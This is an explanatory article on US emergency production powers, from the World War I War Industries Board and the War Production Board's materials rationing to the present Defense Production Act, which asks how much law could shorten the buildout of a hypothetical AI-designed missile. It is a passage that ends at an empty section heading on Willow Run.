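# Emergency legal powers for rapid industrial buildout, from the War Production Board to the Defense Production Act

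## What emergency production powers are and which delays they can shorten

Emergency production powers give a government legal authority to direct private industry, property and labor toward goods it needs in a war or other crisis. A government with all these powers can move its own orders to the front of a factory's queue, decide who gets scarce steel, take land, set aside permit rules, pay for new plants and tell people where to work. The United States used many of them in both world wars and in the Korean War. Some survive in the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct and finance private industry for national defense.

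AI may shorten the time it takes to design a weapon far more than the time it takes to manufacture it. If an AI system produced a superior design tomorrow for, say, an interceptor missile, how much could law shorten the wait before factories produced the missile in quantity?

Whether emergency powers can shorten a delay depends on its cause. Some delays exist because a rule requires a vote, a hearing or a review, and a government can lift the rule. Others come from competition for supplies, such as when another buyer has already ordered a machine tool. The law can change which buyer is served first, but this does not increase the supply. The remaining delays come from physical work, such as pouring concrete, casting rocket motors and training welders. Emergency powers can shorten this work only indirectly, mostly by letting the government pay for more of it to happen at once or allow it to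 start sooner.

### The stages of a buildout

| Stage | Main source of the delay | What law can do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Rule | Pass a statute, or invoke one already in force |
| Money | Rule | Appropriate funds and lift limits on their use |
| Land | Rule (title and price) | Transfer title at once and settle the price later |
| Permits | Rule | Waive or shorten the review |
| Materials and machine tools | Competition, then physical work once suppliers run at full capacity | Put defense orders first and ration what exists |
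| Construction | Physical work | Pay for extra shifts and give the site first call on steel |
| Workers | Competition, then physical work (training) | Hold workers in key jobs or direct them there |
| Testing | Physical work, with some rules | Drop duplicate approvals and accept more risk |
| Rising output | Physical work | Pay for a second production line and promise to buy its output |

At the funding stage, a legal rule can completely block spending on a new weapon. In early December 2026, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, is running on a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding until December 11. The law forbids the department to use this interim money to produce any item that had no production funding in fiscal year 2026 or earlier, or to raise production rates above those the 2026 funds sustained (Congressional Record, 2026).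 The ban would apply to a newly designed missile even if a factory were ready to build it.

Congress can end such a delay with one sentence of legislation. The same law exempts up to $2.853 billion of spending on national security systems from the ban. The ban also covers only the interim money, not older balances in the fund that pays for DPA projects. Many appropriations to that fund stay available until spent, as Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. But the House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists the ban among the standard terms of a stopgap law. Another stopgap looked likely at the end of November, when Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quoted a senator on the appropriations committee who expected one lasting until February or March.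 If it carries the usual terms, the ban will continue.

Delays in getting land and permits also come mostly from legal rules, but some come from physical work. A government can take title to a field in a day and waive the environmental review of the factory it wants there, but it still has to find out whether the ground can support the building and bring in water and power.

The law has different limits for materials and machine tools. Giving a government order priority for a milling machine delays the buyers who were ahead of it, and the toolmaker still ships the same number of machines that month. This can be well worthwhile if the displaced buyer makes lawnmowers. It achieves much less if the displaced buyer makes another missile, and nothing once every buyer in the queue has the same priority.

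Testing combines rules and physical work more closely than any other stage. A new part has to survive heat, vibration and firing trials that can't be rushed, but officials also decide how many trials are enough and whether one service will accept another's results. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a delay comes from the rules and how much from the physical work. In November 2026 the Department of War and the Department of Commerce announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers, in a notice relayed by Newsroom America. The survey was meant to find out how the cost and time of qualification, the process by which a buyer approves a part or production method for use, hold back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in defense. The departments could not sensibly cut the rules before they knew which ones caused delays.

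The stages also overlap, so removing a delay does not always mean the product is finished sooner. Suppose a firm has its money and its site. The permit takes 12 months and construction another 14, so the building is ready in month 26. The machine tools, ordered on the first day, arrive in month 20, six months before the building is ready. Testing and the climb to full output take 10 months more, so the firm reaches full output in month 36.

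If the government waives the permit, the building is ready in month 14 but stands empty until the tools arrive in month 20, and full output comes in month 30. Removing the 12-month permit delay therefore saves only 6 months. If the government instead keeps the permit and gives the tool order priority, the tools arrive in month 12, but this saves no time because the building isn't ready for them. Both measures together bring full output in month 24, with all of that time spent on construction, testing and ramp-up. The time that any one power saves therefore depends on which other delays the government has already removed or shortened.

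### The kinds of power

States have used eight kinds of emergency production powers. A bakery in a town cut off by a flood can illustrate them all.

- *Priority* means that a supplier must serve the government's order before others. The bakery fills the hospital's order before the café's, although the café ordered first.
- *Allocation* is a government decision on who receives a scarce good, and how much. The town has 40 sacks of flour left, and the mayor gives 25 to the bakery, 10 to the school kitchen and 5 to the pizzeria.
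- A *compulsory order* is one that a firm may not refuse. The baker would rather spend the week on wedding cakes, but has to bake the hospital's bread, for pay.
- *Seizure* puts a business or its goods under government control, usually for a time. The baker still refuses, so town officials run the ovens until the water falls.
- *Condemnation* is the compulsory taking of private property for public use, with compensation. The town needs the lot next door for a levee, and the owner has to give it up for a fair price.
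- A *waiver* is a legal decision that a requirement does not apply. The bakery adds a second oven room without the usual three months of public notice.
- *Finance* moves some of the cost or risk of new capacity from the firm to the government. The town promises to buy 500 loaves a day for two years, and the baker can safely borrow for a larger oven.
- *Direction of labor* lets the government decide where people work, or whether they may leave. The baker's assistant may not quit for a better-paid job until the emergency is over.

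US law now provides some of these powers more fully than others. A single sentence in Title I of the DPA, which Levin quotes in full, covers priority, compulsory orders and allocation. It has two limits that matter for a buildout. Only a person or firm that the President finds capable of filling an order must accept it, so the government cannot use an order to create a missile line in a company that has never had one. The priority power also excludes employment contracts, so the government can require missile orders to be filled before lawnmower orders but cannot use the same power to send a lawnmower company's welders to a missile plant.

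Title III of the DPA provides financing. The original act also let the government requisition property, set ceilings on prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control credit. Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. The powers to condemn property and grant waivers come from other statutes.

### Where the powers come from

In the United States, Congress normally delegates emergency powers to the President by statute. The President then makes a finding, a formal statement that the conditions in the statute exist. Before most Title III purchases and subsidies, for example, the President must determine that the item is essential to national defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the chosen form of help is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical one. The President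 may skip this step during a declared national emergency, or when action is needed to avert a shortfall that would severely impair defense.

An executive order of 2012 divided the Title I powers among six cabinet secretaries and gave the Secretary of Commerce authority over most industrial materials and facilities. For the imagined missile, the Secretary of Defense would determine in writing that the program promotes national defense. Officials would then place rated orders, which a supplier must fill before unrated ones, under rules that the Department of Commerce administers. The priority can extend to contracts between private firms, including one with the subcontractor that makes the missile's valves. An order of September 2026 changed the division among departments by letting Interior and Energy each use certain DPA energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production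 Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), a local news report.

Courts can review a president's emergency actions. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In June, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the power to do so, and the mills went back to their owners.

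In the Second World War, Britain gave its government a broad power to make regulations instead of separate powers over orders, materials and factories. The Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, passed in August 1939, days before the war began, allowed regulations for almost any purpose connected with the defense of the country, and these could override existing Acts of Parliament. A second act, in May 1940, let the government require people to place themselves, their services and their property at its disposal. Parliament could still annul a regulation, but a British minister who needed a new power could have a regulation drafted within the government, while an American official in the same position often had to go back to Congress.

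The main American bodies and laws, in order of date:

- 1917: the War Industries Board, which coordinated industry in the First World War
- 1931: the Declaration of Taking Act, which lets the government take title to land before a court settles the price
- August 1940: the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for factories and owned them
- September 1940: the Selective Training and Service Act, which covered compulsory orders and the seizure of plants as well as the military draft
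- January 1942: the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials and pressed firms to convert to military work
- March 1942: the Second War Powers Act, which widened the powers to allocate materials and take property
- September 1950: the Defense Production Act

### Holding a power, invoking it and changing output

Using the DPA involves at least three events, which news reports often treat as one. The power has to be in force, an official has to invoke it, and a factory has to do something it would not otherwise have done, or do it sooner.

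Even the first of these can lapse, because most of the DPA, enacted in 1950, expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 through August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Congress then extended the act to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The September stopgap law moved the date to December 11, when the interim funding also ends. A few sections have no expiry date.

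Congress can also change the conditions for using a power. Title I powers are commonly called "emergency powers", but the President can currently use them without a declared emergency if he judges an order necessary or appropriate for national defense. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Under the bill, a peacetime program to build an AI-designed missile could not use rated orders until the President declared an emergency.

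A statutory power can also go unused for years. Levin found no apparent use of Title III from the late 1960s through the mid-1980s.

Invoking the DPA does not necessarily require anyone to do anything. President Trump invoked it in June 2026, after war with Iran had strained US stocks of munitions, including the interceptor missiles singled out in The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). The memorandum, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, contained a finding that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". That phrase comes from the DPA's section on voluntary agreements, under which competing firms may coordinate their work with some protection from antitrust suits. Such agreements may help, but the finding itself does not give any order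 priority or fund any equipment.

It is harder to show that a power changed output than to show that someone used it. After the 2017 hurricanes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about 14 weeks, by Levin's account, for work that included housing and electrical repairs. To measure how much sooner the ratings restored electricity, one would need to know how suppliers would have ranked those orders on their own. Similarly, the government used Title I for an April 2020 contract under which General Motors was to build 30,000 ventilators for $489.4 million. The effect of the compulsion is the difference between what the company built and what it would have built under an ordinary contract at the same price.

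When the Trump administration turned to the DPA in October 2026 to raise gasoline and diesel output, the experts cited in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* doubted that it would increase refining output and lower prices as officials promised.

Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a memo for the Hudson Institute think tank, judges that the act has filled gaps in particular emergencies but has had mixed results in making lasting strategic improvements to the defense industry. One reason may be that the two tasks face different delays. In a sudden shortage, the goods often already exist or a working factory can make them, so a rated order can settle who gets them first. Lasting capacity requires new buildings, machines and trained people, for which the government needs money and time as well as priority.

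## Setting up an agency that can give orders: the United States in 1917 and 1918

When the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, the President could already compel a munitions maker to fill a government order under a 1916 law. But no agency could decide whose order came first. The Army's supply bureaus, the Navy, the shipbuilders and the Allies all bought for themselves, often from the same steel mills. President Woodrow Wilson took nearly eleven months to put one man in charge of settling these conflicts, and the war ended eight months after that. The government gained its authority in steps while the factories were tooling up, so the dates of those steps help to distinguish delays caused by weak powers from delays caused by physical work.

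### From advice to authority

Congress created the Council of National Defense, a committee of cabinet secretaries, in August 1916. The council could study shortages and recommend remedies. In spring 1917 it formed a General Munitions Board to stop Army and Navy buyers from bidding against each other, but neither service had to obey it. The War Industries Board took over in July and had difficulties similar to those of its predecessors, according to FH Magazine.

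According to the encyclopedia entry *War Industries Board (WIB)*, factories had delivered so little equipment by early 1918 that many leaders in Congress wanted a munitions ministry like Britain's. To prevent this, Wilson strengthened the existing War Industries Board. On March 4, he asked Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street financier, to become its chairman (Wilson, 1918, *Woodrow Wilson to Bernard M. Baruch*). Baruch would decide which goods factories made and delivered first, and how much of a scarce article each agency received. He had the final say on everything except prices, where he had to follow a committee's advice.

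| Date | Body or law | What it allowed | What it did not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1916 | Council of National Defense | Studying needs and advising departments | Giving orders to firms or departments |
| Spring 1917 | General Munitions Board | Bringing Army and Navy buyers together | Overruling either service |
| July 1917 | War Industries Board | Recommending priorities and prices | Enforcing them |
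| March 4, 1918 | The same board under Baruch | Settling conflicts over priority and scarce supplies | Taking over the services' purchasing, or setting prices alone |
| May 20, 1918 | Overman Act | Moving duties and staff between agencies | Any new power over private firms |

The Army and Navy kept doing their own buying. Wilson told Baruch to "let alone what is being successfully done" and to interfere as little as possible with the departments' normal purchasing. Congress appropriated money to the departments, and their officers knew what a shell or a gun carriage had to withstand. In his final report of 1921, Baruch accepted that the supply program had to develop in close harmony with the military one (quoted in Kester 1940, *The War Industries Board, 1917–1918*). Moving all purchasing to the board would also have created something much like the munitions ministry Wilson wanted to avoid.

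The Navy, under its secretary, Josephus Daniels, kept bargaining with suppliers and never fully accepted the board's authority (Rockoff 2004, *Until it's Over, Over There*). Most historians have assumed that this did harm, but Rockoff, an economist, is less sure. A department's willingness to pay more showed how badly it wanted the goods, and the board did not necessarily know which projects mattered most. He concedes that a wartime department could overspend with little penalty, which made a high offer weaker evidence of real need.

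The railroads also stayed outside Baruch's control. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, who was running them by early 1918, warned in *William G. McAdoo to Woodrow Wilson* that nobody could operate them successfully if an outside committee set priorities for transport.

Wilson also wanted power to reorganize the government. Senator Lee Overman introduced a bill to grant it on February 6, 1918, and the Senate had passed it by the end of April, according to Papers Past's *President Wilson Armed with New Powers*. Wilson approved it on May 20. The Overman Act let him transfer duties, staff and records between agencies and set up a single agency for aircraft production. He still had to spend money on the purposes for which Congress had appropriated it, and he had to report to Congress if he wanted to abolish a bureau. These powers lasted for the war and six months afterward, according to the U.S.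 Capitol Visitor Center. The act let Wilson take a disputed function away from a department that obstructed Baruch, but it gave Baruch no new power over a steel company.

### Priority ratings and the railroad jam

To get a priority, a department or contractor applied to the board's priorities staff. Under a circular of July 1, 1918, which Kester quotes, the staff had to judge how much the order would help win the war and how urgent it was. They then assigned it a class, from AA for emergency war work, through A, B and C, to D for work with no claim to priority. Manufacturers filled orders in the higher classes first. The priorities division included people from the food, fuel and railroad administrations, whose leaders had statutory authority, so a firm that ignored a rating had reason to fear losing its coal and freight cars.

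Suppose a forge can make 100 tons of forgings a week and has taken three orders of 100 tons each. The oldest is for an office building's elevators, the next for freight cars and the newest for howitzers. Without ratings, the forge fills the orders as they came in and ships the howitzer forgings in week three. If the howitzer order is rated A, the freight car order B and the elevator order C, it ships the howitzer forgings in week one.

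Then the railroad officials point out that howitzers need freight cars to reach a port, and they get an A too. The office building is for the War Department, so it also gets an A. Nobody has lied, but all 300 tons now have the same rating, so the forge goes back to filling orders by date and the howitzers again wait until week three.

Officials caused this kind of jam on the railroads in 1917, before the board had its full system of classes. They tended to give preference to any car that supposedly carried war goods and to hold back civilian freight. Most of the war traffic was heading for a few eastern ports, and long lines of loaded cars built up with no one to unload them. Rockoff notes that even McAdoo acknowledged that the early priorities had made the congestion worse.

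Rockoff's examples of the same inflation in the ratings of factory orders come from the Second World War. Officials kept adding classes above A until they gave up on ratings as the main control and rationed the metals themselves. The board's 1918 system probably did not run long enough to fail in that way.

The railroad jam led to a coal crisis, and Johnson (1977), in *The Wilsonians As War Managers*, blames much of the crisis on the administration. Demand had pushed the average price of soft coal from $1.16 a ton to $2.30 between 1914 and 1917, and some open-market quotations reached $6 in the summer of 1917. The Interior Secretary was trying to raise output through a committee that coal executives dominated. Other officials blamed the high prices on a conspiracy, and three days after the declaration of war the Justice Department obtained price-fixing indictments against eight people and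 35 companies. Johnson argues that this campaign against monopoly ruined a chance to cooperate and held back coal output for several months.

An extremely cold winter followed, and hundreds of ships sat idle on the East Coast for lack of coal. At the end of 1917 Wilson took control of the railroads, using a power that Congress had granted in 1916, and put McAdoo in charge. The takeover did not clear the tracks at once. On January 17, 1918, Harry Garfield, the Fuel Administrator, ordered manufacturers east of the Mississippi to stop work for fifteen days in all so that coal could move. Industrial production, especially of steel, fell sharply that month, then recovered once the railroads had untangled the traffic.

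### Prices by agreement, with seizure in the background

The board dealt with industry mostly by negotiation. According to *Organization of War Economies (USA)* (Smith, 2018), its 57 committees, each covering a commodity or group of commodities, bargained with trade associations representing the suppliers. Baruch worked largely by persuasion, according to the biographical entry *Bernard M. Baruch*, though the press called him a "czar".

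Price fixing followed the same method. Formally, the price committee and the producers agreed on each price. Frank Taussig, an economist who sat on the committee, wrote in 1919 that most of these agreements were voluntary. But Kester also quotes Taussig's admission that some industries agreed "virtually under duress", because the committee could hint that the government would otherwise commandeer their goods. In the summer of 1917, when steel was extremely expensive, officials seriously discussed commandeering the whole iron and steel industry, but they never tried it.

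The threat was credible because several statutes already allowed the government to requisition goods or plants. An owner who rejected the government's price could collect 50 percent of it immediately under one act of 1917, or 75 percent under later acts, and sue for more. A lawsuit over the price therefore did not have to delay delivery of the steel.

The war effort also needed the output of high-cost producers, so the committee set prices that covered their costs. These prices left efficient firms with large profits. Taxes recovered some of this money, often as much as 82.4 percent of a firm's excess book profits, according to Treasury figures that Kester cites.

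By September 1918 the board could do a great deal with little formal authority. Its circular of September 3 virtually ended construction unrelated to the war. Ten days later the Senate asked what authority the board had to issue it. Baruch cited the powers in Wilson's letter and the shortages of steel, fuel, transport and labor.

### What reached the front

American troops in France fought mainly with foreign guns and aircraft. Ayres, a colonel on the General Staff, compiled a statistical summary for the Secretary of War, *The War with Germany* (1919), which gives the totals up to the armistice of November 11, 1918.

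| American forces in France | Total | US-made | US-made share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery pieces received | 3,499 | 477 | 14% |
| Artillery pieces on the firing line | 2,251 | 130 | 6% |
| Artillery rounds fired, including training | 8,116,000 | 208,327 | 3% |
| Service planes sent to the battle zone | 2,698 | 667 | 25% |

Only 8,400 of the American-made rounds were fired in battle. American factories had made 64 light tanks by the armistice, and the Army fought with 227 it received from the French.

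These shares partly reflect the War Department's decision in June 1917 to equip its first divisions with French and British artillery and to send steel, copper and other materials in return. This arrangement used existing factories, so the troops did not have to wait for new ones. But the department had also hoped that American plants would produce complete guns sooner than they did.

Ships also came late. Johnson lists the Emergency Fleet Corporation, the government's shipbuilding company, among the few major agencies that failed to produce their material in time to be used. Its huge new yard at Hog Island, near Philadelphia, delivered its first ship only after the armistice.

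The United States produced other goods in enormous quantities, including 632 million pounds of smokeless powder during its time in the war, almost exactly as much as France and Britain combined. Some of that powder came from plants that had already been built in the United States to meet British needs earlier in the war.

Output of the late items was also climbing steeply when the fighting stopped. American factories made more than two million complete artillery rounds in August 1918 and more than three million in October. Production of the De Havilland-4, a British observation plane and bomber that Americans had redesigned, had passed 1,100 a month.

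### Why so little arrived in time

Baruch stressed the board's weak authority. Until Wilson's letter of March 1918, the board could not make anyone follow its decisions, and the worst confusion came in the winter before the letter. The strongest controls came afterward, with steel allocation in June and the construction order in September.

But the dates also limit how much this can explain. Rockoff shows that steel output had effectively reached its maximum by the time the country entered the war. Stronger powers could therefore redirect steel but could not quickly increase the supply. Plants that delivered new guns in October 1918 had usually begun tooling up before Baruch took charge. The government had also held the power to compel individual firms since 1916.

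Historians such as Robert Cuff and Paul Koistinen have given more weight to divided administration. Smith notes that Cuff also found that wartime agency heads sometimes exaggerated their influence over the economy, which is a reason for caution about Baruch's version. There is good evidence that uncoordinated buying caused waste. During the 1918 transport shortage, a Buffalo mill was sending shell steel to Cincinnati for forging and back for finishing, while a Cincinnati mill was sending its shell steel to Buffalo. The board rearranged the contracts so that each city used its own steel.

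A similar problem outlasted the March reform. By Ayres's account, planners did not get the parts of an artillery piece to arrive in the right proportions until about the end of the war. After the armistice, factories completed hundreds of guns by making a single missing component. Baruch had been in charge for eight months when the war ended, so giving the board more authority had not been enough to solve the problem.

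Ayres himself emphasized the time that manufacturing takes, and wrote that artillery production involved "irreducible periods of time". He worked for the War Department, whose supply bureaus critics blamed for the delay, so he had a reason to prefer this explanation. His dates allow a better test than his opinion does, because products made under the same divided administration arrived at very different speeds:

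- The Enfield rifle entered production in August 1917, four months after the declaration of war. Several American plants were just finishing large British orders for a similar rifle.
- The light Browning, an automatic rifle, passed its tests in May 1917, and the first ones left the factory nine months later. The heavy Browning machine gun took eleven months.
- American-built De Havilland-4s first flew at the front on August 10, 1918, sixteen months after the declaration. Engineers had to redesign the plane for an American engine.

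The main difference seems to have been how much of the design and the factory already existed. Britain's record also suggests this. Britain set up its munitions ministry within its first year of war, but it did not outproduce the United States in every category. Ayres compared each country's output in its first 20 months of war and found that Britain made more light artillery, while the United States made more heavy artillery and more shells for both types.

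The comparison makes the American effort look better than it was, because American industry had spent more than two years expanding to fill Allied orders before it had to equip an American army. The private nonfarm workforce grew by 2.5 million between 1914 and 1916, but by only 790,000 in the next two years. Rockoff attributes the wartime conversion mostly to money. Federal spending rose from $85 million a month in January 1917 to about $2.1 billion in January 1919.

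The time needed to tool factories therefore explains most of the shortage of guns and planes. Divided administration made the delay worse, especially in the winter of 1917 to 1918, and weak legal authority mattered mainly because it let administration stay divided. An earlier and stronger board might have prevented some of the railroad jam, but it could not have supplied gun factories that nobody had started to build. Earlier orders could have helped more than a stronger board. In December 1916, four months before the declaration of war, the Army ordered 4,000 Vickers machine guns. Only about half had arrived by the end of 1917, but the order allowed 12 of the early divisions to use the Vickers as their heavy machine gun.

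## Allocating materials and converting factories: the War Production Board

The United States began preparing for the Second World War much earlier than it had for the First. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a commission to speed up munitions contracts in May 1940, nineteen months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. When Congress declared war in December 1941, about 15 percent of industrial production was already for war purposes. A month later Roosevelt gave one official, Donald Nelson, more formal authority over industry than Bernard Baruch had held. Munitions output almost quadrupled in 1942 and grew by nearly 80 percent in 1943.

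Monthly figures show that most of this growth came before the Controlled Materials Plan, the government's system for rationing materials, took full effect. That makes it hard to believe that the growth came from the government's controls on materials, and above all from the plan, as many historians have argued.

### The agencies and the statutes

Roosevelt tried weaker arrangements first. In August 1939 he asked a War Resources Board of businessmen for a mobilization plan. The board recommended an all-powerful agency of the kind Baruch favored, and Roosevelt dissolved it in November. The National Defense Advisory Commission of May 1940 included people from industry and labor but could only advise.

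William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, and Sidney Hillman, a union leader, jointly headed the Office of Production Management, which started work in January 1941. It rated contracts by urgency, but so did other agencies. In August 1941 Roosevelt added a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board to set a common policy, with Nelson, an executive at the retailer Sears, as its director. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) point out in *The Paradox of Planning* that Nelson gave orders to the office Knudsen ran, even though Knudsen outranked him on the new board.

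The legal powers also came in steps:

- 1940: a priorities statute let the President put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones.
- 1941: an amendment covered orders for countries receiving American aid and let the President allocate scarce materials.
- After Pearl Harbor: the First War Powers Act let Roosevelt move duties between departments, much as the Overman Act had in 1918.
- January 1942: an executive order of January 16 created the War Production Board and abolished the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board. A separate order of January 24 abolished the Office of Production Management.
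- March 1942: the Second War Powers Act extended allocation to facilities and made violations a crime.

The board cited the priorities statute, both amendments and Roosevelt's executive orders as its authority for an order of December 31, 1942, published in the Federal Register.

Nelson alone held the board's powers, and its other members only advised him. The government's official history of 1946 (two parts are online at ibiblio, *Defensive War* and *Full Tide of War*) lists priorities, allocations, rationing, factories and machine tools among the subjects he controlled. He could also have taken over military purchasing, but he left it with the Army, the Navy and the other buying agencies. He told a Senate committee that a separate buying organization could never have hired the people it needed. He also thought that moving the purchasing would slow production, which had already reached $2.2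 billion a month.

This avoided a disruptive reorganization, but it meant that the services could sign contracts without first asking the board whether the materials existed.

### Ratings, bans and reports from each plant

The government again began with priority ratings, this time from A to C with ten grades under each letter. Officials could avoid blame for late contracts by rating every contract A-1, and prime contractors passed that rating on to their suppliers. Ratings soon inflated, as they had in 1917, when the inflation jammed the railroads. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. During the summer and fall of 1942, dozens and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped for short periods because they had run out of materials.

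A rating could give a tank maker the steel a car maker wanted, but it could not free the car maker's plant and workers, so the government also banned or restricted civilian production. The index to the War Production Board's *Priorities* (1943) lists many "limitation orders", which restricted particular products, and many "conservation orders", which restricted the use of particular materials. In May 1942, for example, a copper order covered the manufacture of new film projectors, although firms could still deliver finished ones. Passenger car production ended the same year. Ford made no civilian vehicles from 1942 to 1945, according to San Diego State University's *Willow Run*.

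A ban could take effect in a day, but refitting the factory took much longer. In peacetime, Ford's output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927 while the company switched from the Model T to the Model A. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, uses this example to show how much production a firm can lose even when it replaces one car with another. Switching from cars to bombers was a bigger change, while trucks were the easy case because the Army could buy them straight from civilian production lines. Duncan (2017), in *Destructive Creation*, a review of Mark Wilson's book of the same name, observes that conversion was also expensive for mid-sized firms.

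The Production Requirements Plan was meant to show how much metal all the military programs needed together, which the board could not learn from ratings or bans. Each manufacturer reported its contracts, its inventory and the materials it wanted, and the board decided how much that manufacturer could buy. The board tried the plan on a voluntary basis from December 1941 and made it compulsory for about 10,000 of the larger war contractors in October 1942.

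The reports showed large excess inventories. But the board had too few staff to make detailed decisions for thousands of plants, and the Army's supply organization attacked the plan as unworkable. The board announced a replacement within weeks of making the plan compulsory.

### The feasibility dispute

By then the board's economists had found that the military programs called for more than the economy could produce, a problem no system of priorities could solve. For 1942 Roosevelt had asked for 60,000 planes, 45,000 tanks, 20,000 antiaircraft guns and 8 million tons of shipping. In January the board added up an incomplete list of the services' programs for the year and got about $60 billion. It estimated that the economy could produce about $40 billion. Factories eventually beat that estimate by 10 percent but still fell more than a quarter short of the programs.

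Simon Kuznets, an economist on the board's staff, may have been the first to identify the mismatch between military demands and the country's productive capacity, in a memo of March 1942. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein 2001) describes how he and Robert Nathan, who chaired the board's Planning Committee, compared those demands with the country's total output and labor force. The Army's supply program for 1942 stood at $62 billion in February. By a later estimate, the entire economy produced about $173 billion of goods and services that year, so the Army alone was asking for roughly a third of total output.

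The generals could argue that high goals made people work harder, but the board answered that impossible goals distorted what factories made. Factories finished easy items ahead of schedule and used up metal, while the difficult items needed alongside them fell behind. Reviewers found that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines. Some supply officers were trying to finish goods in 1942 that would then have sat in storage for two years.

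The argument peaked that fall. On October 6, Nathan told the board that the programs for 1943, which totaled $115 billion, were impossible. According to the Hoover Institution's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book on the dispute, the main opponents were Nathan, Kuznets and their colleague Stacy May on one side, and on the other General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization; Admiral Robinson, the Navy's procurement chief; and Robert Patterson, the Undersecretary of War.

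After two weeks the two sides compromised. The military accepted that its objectives "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production", according to HistoryNet, and Nelson agreed to a materials plan that soldiers and civilians would run together. On November 12 the Army cut its 1942 program to $31 billion, half the February figure and about what industry delivered. Nelson, with Roosevelt's support, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the whole program.

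Aircraft schedules came down in the same way. At different times, planners scheduled between 47,000 and 69,000 planes for 1942, and factories built 46,907. For 1943, planners scheduled as many as 109,000 before lowering the schedule to 86,000, and factories built 84,853.

The economists won the argument but soon lost their position. War Production Board minutes record that the Planning Committee held its last meeting on April 1, 1943, and the board abolished it in June.

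### Rationing steel, copper and aluminum

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had chaired the joint Army and Navy munitions board, designed the new system. He brought the military, a group of automotive engineers and some British advisers together behind locked doors. Their plan came out on November 2, 1942, and controlled only steel, copper and aluminum. Eberstadt expected that an agency with a fixed supply of these metals would have to limit its demands for everything else.

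Seven "claimant agencies", including the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, shared the metals at first. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Every quarter, each agency told the board how much metal its programs required. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agency divided its allotment among its prime contractors, who divided theirs among subcontractors. Each order, down to the steel mill, carried an allotment number that worked like a ration ticket.

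The requests were based on bills of materials, which listed the metal in each finished product. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) instructed manufacturers to include metal lost as scrap and to report the "lead time" between the mill's delivery and the product's completion. If a truck took three months to make, steel for the trucks due in June had to leave the mill in March, so it came out of the first quarter's allotment.

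In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel. The board expected a supply of 15.4 million tons and allotted about 16.7 million, or 85 percent of the requests. It allotted more than the expected supply possibly to keep pressure on the mills.

Suppose the War Department wants 10,000 trucks in that quarter, and each truck takes 3 tons of steel. It asks for 30,000 tons and receives 85 percent of that, or 25,500 tons. It therefore reduces the order to 8,500 trucks and sends the allotment down the chain:

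| Holder | Receives (tons) | Keeps (tons) | Passes on (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Department | 25,500 | 0 | 25,500 to the truck maker |
| Truck maker (prime contractor) | 25,500 | 17,000 for frames and bodies | 8,500 to the axle maker |
| Axle maker (subcontractor) | 8,500 | 6,800 for axle housings | 1,700 to a forge |
| Forge (subcontractor) | 1,700 | 1,700 for shafts | 0 |

Each firm now has the steel for 8,500 trucks. Under the old system, the truck maker would have held a high rating for all 10,000. It might have made 10,000 frames and then found that the forge, competing with other highly rated buyers, had steel for only 7,000 sets of shafts. The company that made the truck's screws sold to too many customers to trace, so it got its steel directly from the board.

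The plan did not control finished parts, so a shipyard could have plenty of steel but no valves. A manufacturer with more top-rated orders than it could fill had to take them in order of date, so the Navy might receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while the Army waited for something it needed urgently. In February 1943 the board began approving delivery schedules for critical parts, and it could move orders from an overloaded plant to one with spare capacity. A more ambitious scheme, which traced each part to the finished weapon, started in June 1943. The board dropped the most demanding portion of this scheme the following February because the paperwork took too much time.

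Competition for parts also limited what a powerful program chief could achieve. In 1942 Roosevelt's government appointed William Jeffers, a railroad president, as Rubber Director to build synthetic rubber plants after Japan cut off natural rubber. Jeffers pushed hard for parts that aircraft and escort ships also needed, and clashed with the officials in charge of those programs. Nelson let him distribute rubber but refused to let him allot the scarce materials needed to build rubber plants. If Jeffers had controlled those materials, the rubber shortage might have ended sooner, but with fewer escort ships built.

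The older controls remained in use. The Manhattan District, the Army organization that built the atomic bomb, worked with priority ratings, production schedules, metal allotments, overriding directives and a separate urgency ranking for machine tools, according to Internet Archive's *General Priorities Program*.

### Willow Run: three months of arrangements, three years of work

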